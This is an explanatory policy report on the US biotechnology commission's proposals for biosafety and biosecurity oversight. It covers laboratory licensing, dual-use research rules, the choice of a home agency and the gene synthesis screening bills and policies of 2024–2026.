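# The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's Proposals on Biosafety and Biosecurity

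## What is the commission, and what did it find wrong with existing oversight?

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) is a temporary body that advises the US Congress on how the engineering of living things affects national security. Congress created it in December 2021 through the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2022, the annual defense policy law. Its final report, published on April 8, 2025, is mainly a plan for competing with China, but one of its 49 recommendations, 4.4A, addresses how the United States should prevent biotechnology accidents and deliberate misuse without holding up useful research.

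### Origins and mandate

NSCEB's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2023) gives the text of the founding law, which provides for twelve members. The chair and the senior minority member of each chamber's armed services committee appoint two each, one a sitting legislator and one an outside expert. Four party leaders in Congress appoint one each. The commission's stated purpose is narrow, to examine emerging biotechnology as it pertains to the work of the Department of Defense. But the law's list of topics includes global competitiveness, ethics, workforce training and anything else the commission considers relevant to national security. The commissioners used this latitude in their final report, which counts economic competitiveness, health, food and energy as parts of national security.

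The commission first met in April 2023. In NSCEB's *Interim Report* (2023), published that December, the commissioners promised a final report for December 2024 and expected to work until June 2026. Both dates slipped, and the final report appeared about four months late. It named eleven commissioners: four members of Congress, two from each party, and seven people from industry, universities and the defense and intelligence agencies. Senator Todd Young of Indiana chaired the commission.

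The commission's closing date has also moved. Under the founding law, the commission would have ended in October 2026, eighteen months after its final report. Representative Ro Khanna, a commissioner, introduced a bill in October 2024 that proposed December 31, 2026 instead; the text is in the legislation tracker Bill Sponsor's *BioTech Innovation and National Security Continuation Act* (2024). In its September 2026 newsletter, NSCEB (2026) states that its authority expires on that date. *NSCEB Publishes Paper on How Biotechnology Can Secure America's Fertilizer Supply* (Bergeson, 2026) describes a paper that the commission released on October 15, so it was still working after the original limit. As of early December 2026, the commission therefore has less than four weeks left.

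*Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025), the summary volume of NSCEB's final report, gives the commission's strategy as "make America innovate faster, and slow China down." It asks the government to commit at least $15 billion over five years, chiefly to draw private capital into the sector. Preventing harm is a small part of this plan by cost, though the executive summary lists recommendation 4.4A among the top priorities. A funding table in the appendices, which open with NSCEB's *Technical Glossary* (2025), assigns $1.04 billion over five years to 4.4A and $5 billion to a single research program on making biology predictable to engineer.

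In their report, the commissioners left natural outbreaks, and most of the defense against biological attack, to other groups such as the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense. They also made an exception to their general stance on China, since one of their four principles for action is to work with other countries, "including China where prudent," on standards for preventing accidents and misuse.

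### What authority the documents carry

The commission is an advisory committee of the legislative branch, so its proposals take effect only when Congress or the president acts on them. By August 1, 2026, Congress had enacted 26 provisions that fully or partly reflect 25 of the commission's recommendations, according to the NSCEB newsletter.

The commission's documents do not all have the same standing, however. All the commissioners formally reviewed the final report, and it reflects their unanimous consensus, so Recommendation 4.4A is a formal position that legislators of both parties share. The commissioners say Congress "must" direct the executive branch to advance "safe, secure, and responsible" biotechnology. They offer the new federal body that would carry this out only as "one solution," so a legislator could accept the recommendation and reject the body.

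The 2024 white papers, which commission staff wrote with input from the commissioners, carry less authority. The National Academies' *Workshop Background Reading* (2024) reprints the January papers on artificial intelligence and biotechnology, which carry a notice that their content does not necessarily represent positions the commission has officially adopted. NSCEB's *Gene Synthesis Security* (2024), from April, carries the same notice. NSCEB's *Strengthening Gene Synthesis Security* (2024), from June, describes its contents as ideas the commission "is considering" on the way to official recommendations. An idea from a staff paper counts as the commission's position only if the commissioners included it in the final report.

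The commissioners issued the interim report in their own name, but presented it as an account of their findings so far and a plan for further research.

### The basic terms

Much of the argument about 4.4A depends on a few easily confused terms. Biosafety covers the practices and equipment, such as wearing gloves, that prevent accidental exposure to dangerous biological material or its accidental release. Biosecurity covers measures against theft, misuse and deliberate release, such as locking the freezer where samples are kept, and it extends to information and technology as well as physical samples.

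Biosafety levels, numbered 1 to 4, set out the protective measures a laboratory needs, with level 4 the strictest. They cover containment but don't address whether an experiment is a good idea.

Dual-use research is legitimate life science whose results or materials could also be used to cause harm. Much of biology fits this broad definition, so US policy relies on a narrower category, "dual use research of concern." The NSCEB glossary defines this as research that can reasonably be expected to produce something that could be misapplied, with little or no modification, to pose a significant threat.

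The Federal Select Agent Program oversees who may possess, use and transfer select agents, which are pathogens and toxins on a federal list. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention runs the program jointly with the Agriculture Department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service. Whether the program applies depends on the material rather than its intended use, so it covers anthrax bacteria sitting in a freezer but not a worrying experiment on a microbe that isn't on the list.

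Gene synthesis makes physical DNA from a digital sequence. Gene sequencing is the reverse process, which reads physical DNA into digital data. Researchers mostly order their DNA from specialist companies. Synthesis screening means checking the customer and the order before filling it. Older safeguards work by guarding pathogen samples, but someone who can synthesize a pathogen's DNA may not need a sample.

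### The diagnosis and its evidence

In the NSCEB's 2023 interim report, the commissioners called existing oversight insufficient for ethical and legal questions such as the editing of human genomes, and they planned to study who had suffered from biotechnology in the past. By 2025 their emphasis had shifted toward speed and the burden on researchers. In *Protect Against the Harms of Biotechnology*, section 4 of the final report's fourth chapter, the commissioners begin by arguing that the government imposes safety requirements on laboratories but does little to help build the tools for meeting them, and that the market will not necessarily pay for such tools by itself.

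The commission calls the government's existing tools "blunt and reactive." The bluntest is the moratorium, which halts a whole line of research. People resort to it when science has moved beyond the existing rules and the rules cannot adapt in time. Every unexpected halt wastes money and time and erodes public trust.

The evidence for this is weaker than it could be. The commissioners give two cases. The first, for which they cite Susan Wright's history, is the pause that geneticists called on their own work in the early days of genetic engineering. That pause arguably counts in favor of moratoria, since by the commission's own account scientists then worked with the government on a system of oversight. The second is the March 2023 open letter that asked for a pause on large AI experiments, but it had nothing to do with biology, and no general pause followed. The commissioners leave out the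 best example for their side. From October 2014 to December 2017, the federal government paused funding for certain experiments that could make influenza, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous.

Lists are the other main tool. A list such as the one behind the Federal Select Agent Program works well when scientists already know how dangerous an organism is. It works badly for new or poorly understood organisms, because each is controlled only after someone recognizes the danger and adds it to the list. This part of the diagnosis is better supported. The NSCEB chapter cites a 2023 article by Piers Millett and colleagues in the journal *Health Security* on the limits of such lists, and the logic is hard to dispute, since a designer who alters a known organism or assembles a new one can end up with something that no list names.

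The commissioners write that the government does not routinely evaluate either tool, and so cannot tell how much they hinder innovation or improve safety. They cite a 2023 casebook on laboratory risk management by Daniel Greene and colleagues at Stanford. If the claim is right, it may be the most important one in the chapter, but it also undermines the commissioners' statement that the present system places an "undue burden" on researchers. Without measurements of the system's effects, they have no firm basis for calling the burden undue, because the accidents it prevented could justify it.

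The commission also says that responsibility is scattered across the government. Many agencies and offices inspect laboratories and require reports from them. According to the commission, inspectors check the same things and ask the same questions on different timetables, which frustrates laboratory staff. It adds that many of the agencies responsible for part of biosafety or biosecurity treat that work as peripheral to their main mission and have little incentive to take it on.

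The chapter cites no source for either claim. It doesn't count inspections, estimate the hours lost or name the agencies that neglect the work. Both claims presumably rest on the commission's consultations with more than 1,800 people in over 30 countries, which covered every topic in the report. That is a serious effort, and officials and laboratory managers are the right people to ask about duplicated paperwork, but outsiders cannot check what they said. The mix of people consulted also matters, because those who undergo inspections know the burden but are less well placed to judge what inspections prevent. According to the NSCEB interim report, the commission had engaged with about 174 companies and industry associations, 60 government bodies and 33 colleges and universities by November 2023.

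The milder claim, that the work is spread out, has some support. *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (Frazer, Moss and Evans, 2025), a presentation by commission staff to a National Academies committee, maps the existing functions, including the select agent program, guidelines for research with recombinant DNA (DNA that scientists have combined from different sources), oversight of dual-use research, and guidelines for synthesis screening. Laboratory oversight appears in more than one place on the map. Gene synthesis is the clearest case, since the Department of Health and Human Services, the FBI and the White House science office each held part of the policy, and the standards were voluntary as of February 2025. This evidence doesn't show that the agencies care little about the task, which is a claim about motives and the hardest part of the diagnosis to verify.

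The commission's last criticism is that rules go out of date faster than the government revises them. The commissioners say the government took 13 years to update its guidance on gene synthesis screening and 10 years to modernize its oversight of dual-use research and of work on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. The health department issued the screening guidance in 2010 and revised it in 2023. The 10 years seem to run from the 2014 policy for research institutions to its replacement in May 2024. That count omits the separate review that the health department adopted in 2017 for funding research on enhanced pandemic pathogens. A long gap between versions also doesn't prove failure, because a rule that still works needs no revision. For gene synthesis, the commissioners' view that the guidance was outdated is more plausible, because prices have fallen and the number of users has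 grown.

Their complaint about the select agent program is harder to assess. They write that calls for a "foundational reassessment" have not led to the necessary changes, and cite a federal committee's report from 2015. That report can show that people called for reform, but not what the government did in the following decade.

In June 2026, the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit policy organization, reached a conclusion about pace that was similar to the commission's but somewhat harsher. Its *Transforming American Biosecurity* says that US biosecurity tools have fallen behind both the technology and the threats, and that the governance system is "structurally incapable" of detecting and responding to certain classes of threat.

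## What would the proposed federal body do about laboratories and dual-use research?

Recommendation 4.4A is a single sentence that does not specify how the executive branch should act. In the supporting text, the commissioners describe their "one solution," a new body in the Department of Commerce. They considered one alternative, letting each agency handle its own share of the work, as in a plan the health and homeland security departments published in December 2024. They rejected that approach because it would leave responsibility scattered and rules slow to change.

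The body would help innovators and also write and enforce the rules they work under. Those roles can conflict, and the supporting text doesn't explain how the body would combine them.

### Finding risks, funding research and spreading good practice

The NSCEB chapter gives the body five duties, the first of which is to look for emerging risks. Its staff would test equipment and advanced tools in the laboratory and study the disclosures that companies and universities already make. They would also run a whistleblower channel, regular forums and a new no-fault system for reporting accidents and near misses without fear of punishment.

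The case for no-fault reporting is strong because too little is known about how laboratory accidents happen. *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (Snyder, Epstein and colleagues, 2025), one of three agency designs that the commissioners cite, refers to a 1979 analysis of more than 4,000 laboratory-acquired infections, whose author could not identify the immediate cause of 80% of them. In a later review of 309 published infections, the cause was unknown in 9%, though researchers are probably more likely to publish the cases they understand. Airlines and hospitals have used no-fault systems for years, and Snyder and colleagues credit those systems with reducing errors.

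But people report mistakes only if they trust whoever receives the report. Many scientists still remember the prosecution of the plague researcher Thomas Butler, who in 2003 could not account for 30 vials of the bacterium. Snyder and colleagues would therefore give the reporting system to a semi-independent board and keep its reports out of penalty proceedings, except in cases of recklessness, intentional misconduct or fraud. The commissioners put reporting and enforcement in the same body and mention no barrier between them. Congress could easily add such a barrier and probably should.

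The body's second duty is to fund safety research, modeled on the government's Advanced Research Projects Agencies, which back risky attempts at hard problems. Projects could include machine learning that estimates how worrying an unfamiliar organism is, or methods to help biosafety officers handle cases that don't fit existing policy. The body could also test new safeguards in a "sandbox," a controlled trial with the people who would have to use them. According to Snyder and colleagues, most current requirements rest on judgment and experience rather than systematic study, and the rules have mostly built up over time. If that is right, research could make laboratories safer and show which requirements to drop.

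NTI (2025), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to reserve 1 to 2 percent of federal biotechnology investment for biosafety and biosecurity innovation. That would be $150–300 million over five years out of the commission's proposed $15 billion. The commissioners want $1.04 billion for recommendation 4.4A, about 7 percent of the total, but that money would also have to cover the body's other duties.

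The commissioners say less about the two duties that depend on persuasion. The first is to standardize good practice across the agencies that fund research, encourage laboratories to adopt new safeguards, and train staff. Training seems to be needed, since only 41% of the life scientists who responded to one survey cited by Snyder and colleagues knew what "dual use" meant in their own field. The second duty is to improve standards with foreign partners and share technical advances with them.

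### Consolidating and enforcing the rules

The remaining duty would change the most for laboratories. The body would "immediately" modernize and oversee the Federal Select Agent Program and enforce synthesis screening. It would revise other biosafety and biosecurity policies, including those on dual-use research, "over time." It would also license high-containment laboratories and accredit biosafety and biosecurity staff, though the commissioners give no timetable for either. It would help other agencies with overlapping problems, such as the cybersecurity of biological data, and stay in close contact with the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security.

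The commissioners never define "modernizing" the select agent program, but their sources suggest two quite different readings. The narrow one is to make the existing program less cumbersome. FTAC (2015), the federal Fast Track Action Committee whose report the commissioners cite, recommended letting scientists cleared at one laboratory move to another without waiting for a new security assessment, and speeding up approvals in emergencies. The emergency problem was still unresolved eight years later, when Congressional Research Service (2023) analysts noted that exemptions for public health emergencies last at most 60 days. They added that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, wanted the risks of that limit assessed.

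The broader reading is that the program would stop relying on a list. Snyder and colleagues would keep the list at first, exempt low-risk strains, create a procedure for new or modified organisms and eventually regulate by risk. The government does revise the list. In a Federal Register (2024) notice, for example, the health department proposed removing three species of *Brucella* bacteria and moving Nipah virus into the program's top security tier. But such revisions only change which organisms are on the list. The commission's criticism of lists supports the broader reading, as does its interest in tools for judging unfamiliar organisms. Under either reading, Congress would have to act, because statutes assign the program to the health and agriculture departments.

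Licensing could matter more than any change to the list. The United States has no general license for laboratories at biosafety levels 3 and 4 (BSL-3 and BSL-4). A laboratory must register with the select agent program if it holds select agents, and federal funding brings further conditions. Privately funded research generally falls outside federal policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity*. In 2009, the GAO asked the health department to name a single entity to assess the risk from this gap, and it repeated the request in 2023. Requiring every BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratory to have a license, whoever funds its work, would close much of the gap.

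The commissioners call for a "comprehensive" licensing system but give few details. They don't say what a laboratory must show to get a license, how often inspectors would visit or what would happen after a violation. Snyder and colleagues are more specific. They suggest setting standards for the design and operation of high-containment laboratories, certifying compliance or requiring a third party to do so, and inspecting more often where the work is riskier or the institution's record is worse.

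Licensing would depend on the containment level, so it would miss a risky experiment that a laboratory had judged suitable for level 2. It might also encourage some laboratories to choose the lower level, unless someone checked those judgments.

Accreditation would address a weakness in the biosafety workforce. Biosafety officers have few formal training or credential programs, and many are nearing retirement. Existing standards don't settle what training or experience the job requires. The commissioners don't say whether unaccredited staff would have to stop working in licensed laboratories.

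Some of the scientists whom Snyder and colleagues consulted feared that the proposed oversight would slow research. Snyder and colleagues answer that Canada, Switzerland and the United Kingdom have more unified oversight, and that their output in the life sciences rivals or exceeds that of the United States. Switzerland even requires laboratories that do moderate- or high-risk work to carry 20 million francs of insurance against harm to people and property. The comparison shows that strict oversight and productive science can coexist, but a new American system could still slow research, since those countries differ from the United States in much else, including how they fund research.

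### A project that no list covers

Suppose a federally funded university team wants to alter an insect virus, which farmers already spray as a pesticide, so that it kills more kinds of pest. The virus doesn't infect people and isn't a select agent. The university's biosafety officer worries that the new version might also kill bees.

Under the rules in force when the commission reported in April 2025, the select agent program has no role. The university's biosafety committee reviews the project under National Institutes of Health (NIH) guidelines. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* describes these guidelines as focusing on matters such as containment, protective equipment and occupational health. The committee can make sure the virus stays in the laboratory, but it is largely not the committee's task to decide whether anyone should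 create it. The Environmental Protection Agency becomes involved when someone wants to spray the virus on a field. The federal dual-use policies of the time cover listed agents, so they don't apply either. The officer can raise the concern with colleagues, but no federal office is responsible for addressing it.

Under the commission's plan, the officer could take the case to the new body. Its staff might suggest testing the virus on bee cells before going further, using a method the body had already tried. They could record the case for the next university with a similar project to consult, and propose a new rule if such cases kept appearing. This would be an improvement, but the commissioners don't say whether the body could stop the project. A laboratory license would give it no leverage, because work on an insect virus probably wouldn't need level 3 containment. Unless the body had already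 written a suitable rule, the outcome would depend on whether the team took its advice.

### Dual-use research since 2024

The May 2024 White House policy combined the separate rules for dual-use research of concern and for pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. Universities prepared for it to take effect on May 6, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

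The earlier rules did a poor job of identifying the research they were meant to cover. Between 2017 and 2024, officials referred only four projects to the health department's committee on enhanced pandemic pathogens. Snyder and colleagues compare this with a survey of biosafety professionals, in which 53 of 368 respondents at federally funded institutions said their workplace did research that might create such pathogens. The survey figure is probably too high, because some respondents shared an employer and some may have misunderstood the definition, but it is still hard to reconcile with only four referrals.

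The 2024 policy was never tested in practice. On May 5, 2025, the day before it was due to start, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace it. The order also suspended federal funding for research that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function," meaning work that could make a biological agent more harmful. The science office missed its deadline, and Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers geneticist who had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

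The replacement is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). It is dated July 20, and according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the administration released it on July 28. That was almost eleven months late. The policy sorts research by its likely results and names seven outcomes, including greater transmissibility, resistance to treatment, a changed host range and the revival of an extinct agent. The government won't fund a project that aims at one of these outcomes, or has a substantial risk of producing one, if the result could do serious damage to society. If a project could lead to one of these outcomes, an agency may fund it only after a review.

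That review has several steps:

- The lead scientist states in writing whether the proposal meets either definition.
- If it might, the scientist and a university panel of at least five members weigh its risks and benefits.
- If a federal agency is considering funding the project, they also write a plan to ensure that no prohibited work takes place.
- A single federal review body then makes a recommendation to the agency, normally within 90 days.

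Scientists who get prohibited results must stop work and report them within 24 hours. If they fail to recognize and report such results, they can lose their funding and be barred from federal life-science funding for up to five years. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists say their work raises no concern.

The insect virus project would now probably go to review, because changing a virus's host range is one of the seven outcomes and mass bee deaths could plausibly count as serious damage to agriculture. The 2025 suspension would block its funding until agencies have issued guidance and the review system is running. The policy's deadlines for those steps run from October 18, 2026 to January 16, 2027. If a company with no federal money did the same experiment, the policy would only encourage it to follow similar procedures, though ignoring them could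 hurt its chances of federal funding later.

Parts of the policy match the commission's approach. The policy replaces a limited list of pathogens with an assessment of consequences, a change that Cobb (2026) also emphasizes in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*. It moves the federal review of potentially dangerous projects into one body. The science office must revisit the policy at least every four years, which would prevent another ten-year wait.

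The differences are larger. Since May 2025, the government has relied on a funding halt, a tool the commissioners call blunt. The policy penalizes honest failures of recognition, whereas the commission wanted no-fault reporting. It adds a written statement to every federal life-science proposal, which is hard to reconcile with the commission's wish to reduce the burden on researchers. It also leaves the select agent program unchanged, although the commissioners put that program first. The new review body judges proposals but doesn't fund safety research, license laboratories or develop new methods. Privately funded work remains mostly outside the rules because, according to the policy, a ban covering everyone would need new legislation.

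The 2026 policy and the commission also differ in principle. The policy starts from the view that nobody should ever do certain experiments. The commissioners write about managing risk while keeping the benefits, and never say whether some research is too dangerous to do even with safeguards. Someone who thinks such research exists could reasonably prefer the policy on this point, whatever its other faults.

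Expert criticism so far has mostly concerned the executive order. Gillum (2025), in *Better Biosecurity for the Bioeconomy*, called the order and related bills "top-down, rigid, and reactive" because they concentrate on federally funded proposals while risks keep changing as the research proceeds. In *Getting Serious About Improving Biosafety*, which published replies to that article in Issues in Science and Technology, a research fellow at the American Enterprise Institute warned that partisan framing could make oversight change with each administration, and a bioethicist at the University of Texas Medical Branch argued that heavy restrictions could leave the country less prepared for a pandemic. The 2026 policy partly addresses Gillum's criticism by requiring scientists to keep checking their work after funding begins. It does little to stop oversight from changing with each administration,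 because a later president could replace it as easily as this one replaced the previous policy. A body created by Congress would last longer.

### Commerce or an independent agency

The commissioners call the Department of Commerce the "logical" home for the new body. They say the department has a culture of promoting innovation, a focus on security and, through the National Institute of Standards and Technology, experience in measurement and setting standards.

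They cite three earlier proposals for a new body. In 2022, Ryan Ritterson and colleagues called for a national agency for biorisk management. David Gillum, Rebecca Moritz and Gregory Koblentz designed an independent National Biosafety and Biosecurity Agency in 2024, and Snyder and colleagues proposed an authority of their own in January 2025. The two later designs resemble the commission's in many ways. Both would take over the select agent program, collect incident reports, sponsor safety research, and cover research regardless of who funds it.

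Independence is central to both designs, but the commissioners left it out of their proposal. Snyder and colleagues want an authority that reports to the president and whose director the president could remove only for cause. It would be separate from every department that "funds, conducts, or promotes" life-science research. Gillum, Moritz and Koblentz would also separate their agency from research funders, and would bar it from conducting or funding high-risk biology itself.

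Commerce seems to fail the test that Snyder and colleagues set, and the commission's own plan would worsen the department's conflict of interest. The NSCEB funding table includes a $1.065 billion fund for Commerce to invest in technology startups, slightly more than the whole budget for 4.4A. Commerce would then have a stake in the growth of biotechnology companies and the power to restrict their work. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Congress split it up in 1974 largely for that reason.

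The best reply is that Commerce would have less of a conflict than the departments now in charge. The health and agriculture departments fund pathogen research and run their own high-containment laboratories. Under the GAO's standard, an independent overseer should be structurally separate from the organizations it oversees. Commerce comes closer to that for most pathogen research than the current arrangement does. Its export control bureau also already restricts sales by companies the department promotes. Snyder and colleagues cite the Federal Aviation Administration as a successful model, though it sits inside the Department of Transportation.

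This reply works better for university virology than for commercial biotechnology, where Commerce's interest in growth is strongest. Legal safeguards might matter more than which department houses the body. Congress could give the body its own budget, protect its director from dismissal and separate its inspectors from the investment fund. The commissioners propose none of these. A fully independent agency would avoid the problem, but it would be harder to get through Congress, as Gillum and his co-authors acknowledge.

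Outside experts have supported the general idea more than the choice of Commerce. NTI agrees with the commission that a new entity is needed, but wants it to be "agile and independent." A former commission adviser who helped draft 4.4A wrote in Issues in Science and Technology that Gillum's agency aligns with the recommendation. This is evidence of what the drafters intended, but hardly an independent endorsement. The adviser also wrote that this kind of oversight has no "natural home" in government, which seems at odds with the report's confidence in Commerce.

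The Federation of American Scientists leaves the question of where to put the proposed body to political negotiation. It sets out seven requirements, including that the body have authority over privately funded research and that new rules be tried out before full use. The federation writes that the commissioners unanimously recommended the consolidated body, which is a firmer description than the commissioners' own, "one solution." Congress has not created the body, and the 2026 Senate bill on biosecurity would only order the White House to study consolidation and plan for it.

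### Detecting unknown pathogens

Lists also limit how the government looks for outbreaks. Current systems search almost entirely for known organisms, so they can miss a new virus, especially one that spreads without symptoms. NSCEB's *Additional Considerations* (2025), a companion to the 49 recommendations, suggests a Defense Department program to find harmful pathogens that nobody has identified yet. The program would sequence all the genetic material in a sample and look for anything threatening. The department would have one year to write a plan and two years to put the system into operation, including at some of its bases overseas.

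## How should orders for synthetic DNA be screened, and what has become policy?

The commissioners want their proposed federal body to enforce synthesis screening from the start, but their final report gives little detail about how screening should work. Most of the detail is in two papers that commission staff published in 2024. Members of Congress have since introduced screening bills, and the White House issued its own policy in November 2026.

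### From order to shipment

In the April 2024 paper, NSCEB staff describe the usual process. A researcher designs a sequence and sends it to a gene synthesis company. The company, or an outside firm working for it, checks the sequence for signs of danger and then checks the researcher. If the company approves the order, it makes and ships the DNA. If it refuses, it may alert the authorities.

Suppliers screen an order by comparing its DNA sequence with known sequences. Under the federal framework of April 2024, software examined the order in stretches of 200 nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA, according to a guide from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025). If the closest known match to a stretch came from a select agent or, for international orders, from something on the Commerce Department's export control list, the supplier treated the stretch as a sequence of concern.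 Stretches that also occurred identically in something unregulated were exempt, since dangerous microbes share much of their DNA with harmless relatives. Suppliers could also compare the proteins that the DNA would encode, because different DNA sequences can produce the same protein.

An order that matches a dangerous sequence may still be legitimate. Vaccine developers, for example, have good reasons to order parts of dangerous viruses, so the supplier has to find out who the customer is and whether the request makes sense.

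### What screening misses

Staff called this process the best case and wrote that many orders received no screening. Part of the problem was that the rules were voluntary. The health department's 2023 guidance differed from the 2017 protocol of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, and companies could ignore both. No law required a company to act on a suspicious order, and the government knew little about what companies actually did.

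Experts also disagreed about what to look for. They accepted that sequences from certain known pathogens deserved attention, but disputed which parts of those sequences were dangerous and how to judge new sequences. The danger may depend on how much of a virus's genome the customer orders. Staff worried that AI could eventually help people design harmful sequences that don't resemble any in a database.

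Benchtop synthesizers let users make DNA without placing an order. Staff cited a projection that, between 2026 and 2029, these machines would be able to make sequences as long as the genomes of the smallest viruses. They added that no standards protected the machines or the screening databases from tampering.

Staff feared that an American mandate alone could drive customers and suppliers to countries without rules. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that a mandate could instead lead foreign suppliers to meet American requirements, because they would have to do so to keep or win American customers. For that to happen, the rule would have to cover sales to American customers wherever the supplier is located, and American officials would still find it harder to audit a company abroad.

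The staff paper's largest concession is that no screening system is likely to stop a sophisticated state or group, which could make its DNA without a commercial supplier. Staff expected screening to catch mainly accidental orders and unskilled people. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is more hopeful. He wants companies to screen every customer because this would also obstruct skilled people acting alone (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of coverage in the journal *Science*). Esvelt and the staff disagree partly about how easily one skilled person could make the necessary DNA without help. A state laboratory surely could, but it is less clear whether a lone scientist could, and the answer will change as benchtop machines improve.

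### A system that revises itself

In June 2024, NSCEB staff proposed that Congress put one organization in charge of a repeating cycle that starts with pilots, in which a representative group of suppliers and users would try out rules before they applied to the whole industry. Every DNA supplier and maker of DNA synthesis machines based in the United States, or shipping to it, would then have to meet baseline security standards.

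The organization would run exercises to verify that companies met those standards, instead of relying on the companies' own assurances. It would also run voluntary stress tests to measure what the standards cost and find what they missed even when companies applied them properly.

Reporting was the most original part of the plan. Companies set their own thresholds for reporting suspicious activity, and staff wrote that many set them so high that they made few reports. The government would instead define several tiers of concern. Reports in the lowest tier would be easy to file and perhaps automatic. Analysts could then look for patterns across the industry and check whether the definition of a sequence of concern worked well. A forum of companies, users and officials would discuss the results, and the organization would revise the standards and repeat the process.

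Staff warned that a law without this capacity to adapt could be ineffective, too burdensome or even harmful to security. They gave no examples, but a statute that fixed a minimum length for screening, for instance, would let attackers evade it by placing shorter orders. A rigid duty to report every match could flood the FBI with reports of harmless orders, or lead suppliers to use software that found fewer matches. There is also some historical support for the warning. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes American practice as a progression of reactive steps that followed the chemical synthesis of poliovirus in 2002.

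The final report kept the staff's general approach, including trials of new safeguards and regular forums. The commissioners also decided whether the government or a public-private partnership should be in charge, which staff had left open. They didn't include the staff's proposal for tiered reporting of suspicious orders.

### The bills in Congress

The legislation closest to this approach is the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 3741, which Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced on January 29, 2026. The Federation of American Scientists says the commission partly inspired the bill, and the bill's text supports this by naming the commission among those who found gaps in federal oversight. An NSCEB newsletter lists S. 3741 among endorsed legislation.

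The bill would give the Commerce Department one year to write binding rules for anyone who sells synthetic DNA or RNA, or the machines that make it, to people in the United States. Sellers would have to verify their customers and screen orders against a federal list of sequences of concern. They would also need a way to share information, while protecting customers' privacy, to detect orders for a dangerous sequence split among several suppliers. Officials could use a fast procedure to add newly recognized threats to the list provisionally.

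Commerce would audit suppliers and test them at random intervals with orders from testers posing as attackers, a practice called red-teaming. A supplier that failed would get a grace period to fix the problem before losing its certification. The attorney general could sue suppliers that broke the screening or customer rules, and a court could order them to stop and award damages of up to $500,000 against an individual or $750,000 against a company. The text also allows a lawsuit when a supplier doesn't fix a problem within the grace period, but the subparagraph it cites for that period doesn't exist.

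The bill describes screening as a "stopgap" until the government has a broader strategy, and two other parts of it go beyond DNA orders. Commerce's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would have a year to set up a sandbox for testing biosecurity tools and new methods of governance. The White House science office would have 90 days to assess all federal oversight of biosafety and biosecurity and write a plan to improve it. Within 90 more days, the office would have to start carrying out the plan under existing law and tell Congress whether a new government entity is needed.

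S. 3741 addresses much of the staff's concern about rigid laws by leaving the technical details to regulations, which Commerce would have to review at least every two years. However, it omits tiered reporting and does not explicitly require companies to tell law enforcement about suspicious orders. Commerce could perhaps add such a requirement by regulation, but Congress could deal directly with the companies' low rate of reporting, which was one of the clearest failures that staff identified.

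The House bill, H.R. 10197, came seven months later. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) gives its purpose as improving the security of nucleic acid synthesis "in interstate and foreign commerce." That wording may reflect an interest in exports, although a title doesn't settle a bill's scope. S. 3741 covers only sales to people in the United States. In NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026), Hayley Severance and Jake Jordan write that each bill has strengths and that Congress should combine them into a law covering sales to both American and foreign customers.

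Neither bill has become law. S. 3741 went to the Senate commerce committee, and Klobuchar was still its only cosponsor in April, according to AIP's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). H.R. 10197 went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee when it was introduced on August 31. Both will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and NTI is now aiming for a law early in the next one.

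A narrower bill, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act (H.R. 3029), has advanced further. The House passed it in July 2026, according to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds House Passage of Bipartisan Biosecurity and Geothermal Legislation*. The bill would direct NIST to develop technical standards for screening, but supporters said in the House debate, transcribed in the Congressional Record's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*, that it would not create a new regulatory regime.

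### The White House policy of November 2026

The executive branch acted before Congress did. On November 5, 2026, it released the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6) to carry out Executive Order 14292, which also led to the new rules on dangerous research. The policy came out 15 months after the order's deadline. It shares several ideas with the commission's staff papers, but so do many other proposals, so the overlap doesn't show that the commission influenced it.

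The policy works through federal money. Anyone who receives federal life-science funding, directly or through another recipient, will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified "Adherent Suppliers." To qualify, a supplier must:

- send orders of 50 nucleotides or more to a screening service that NIST has verified
- verify its customers' identities and legitimacy
- report flagged orders to the federal authorities
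- keep its records for at least eight years

NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them, and test screeners and suppliers with adversarial orders. The health department will publish the list of certified suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026), a guide from a company that trains research staff. These duties address several of the staff's 2024 complaints, especially the lack of a common standard and the reliance on companies' own statements.

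The rule for benchtop machines is stricter than before. A new machine may run only jobs that a verified screener has authorized, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. Older machines are exempt. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out in 王's report that many of these are already in use and that the policy only encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy them back.

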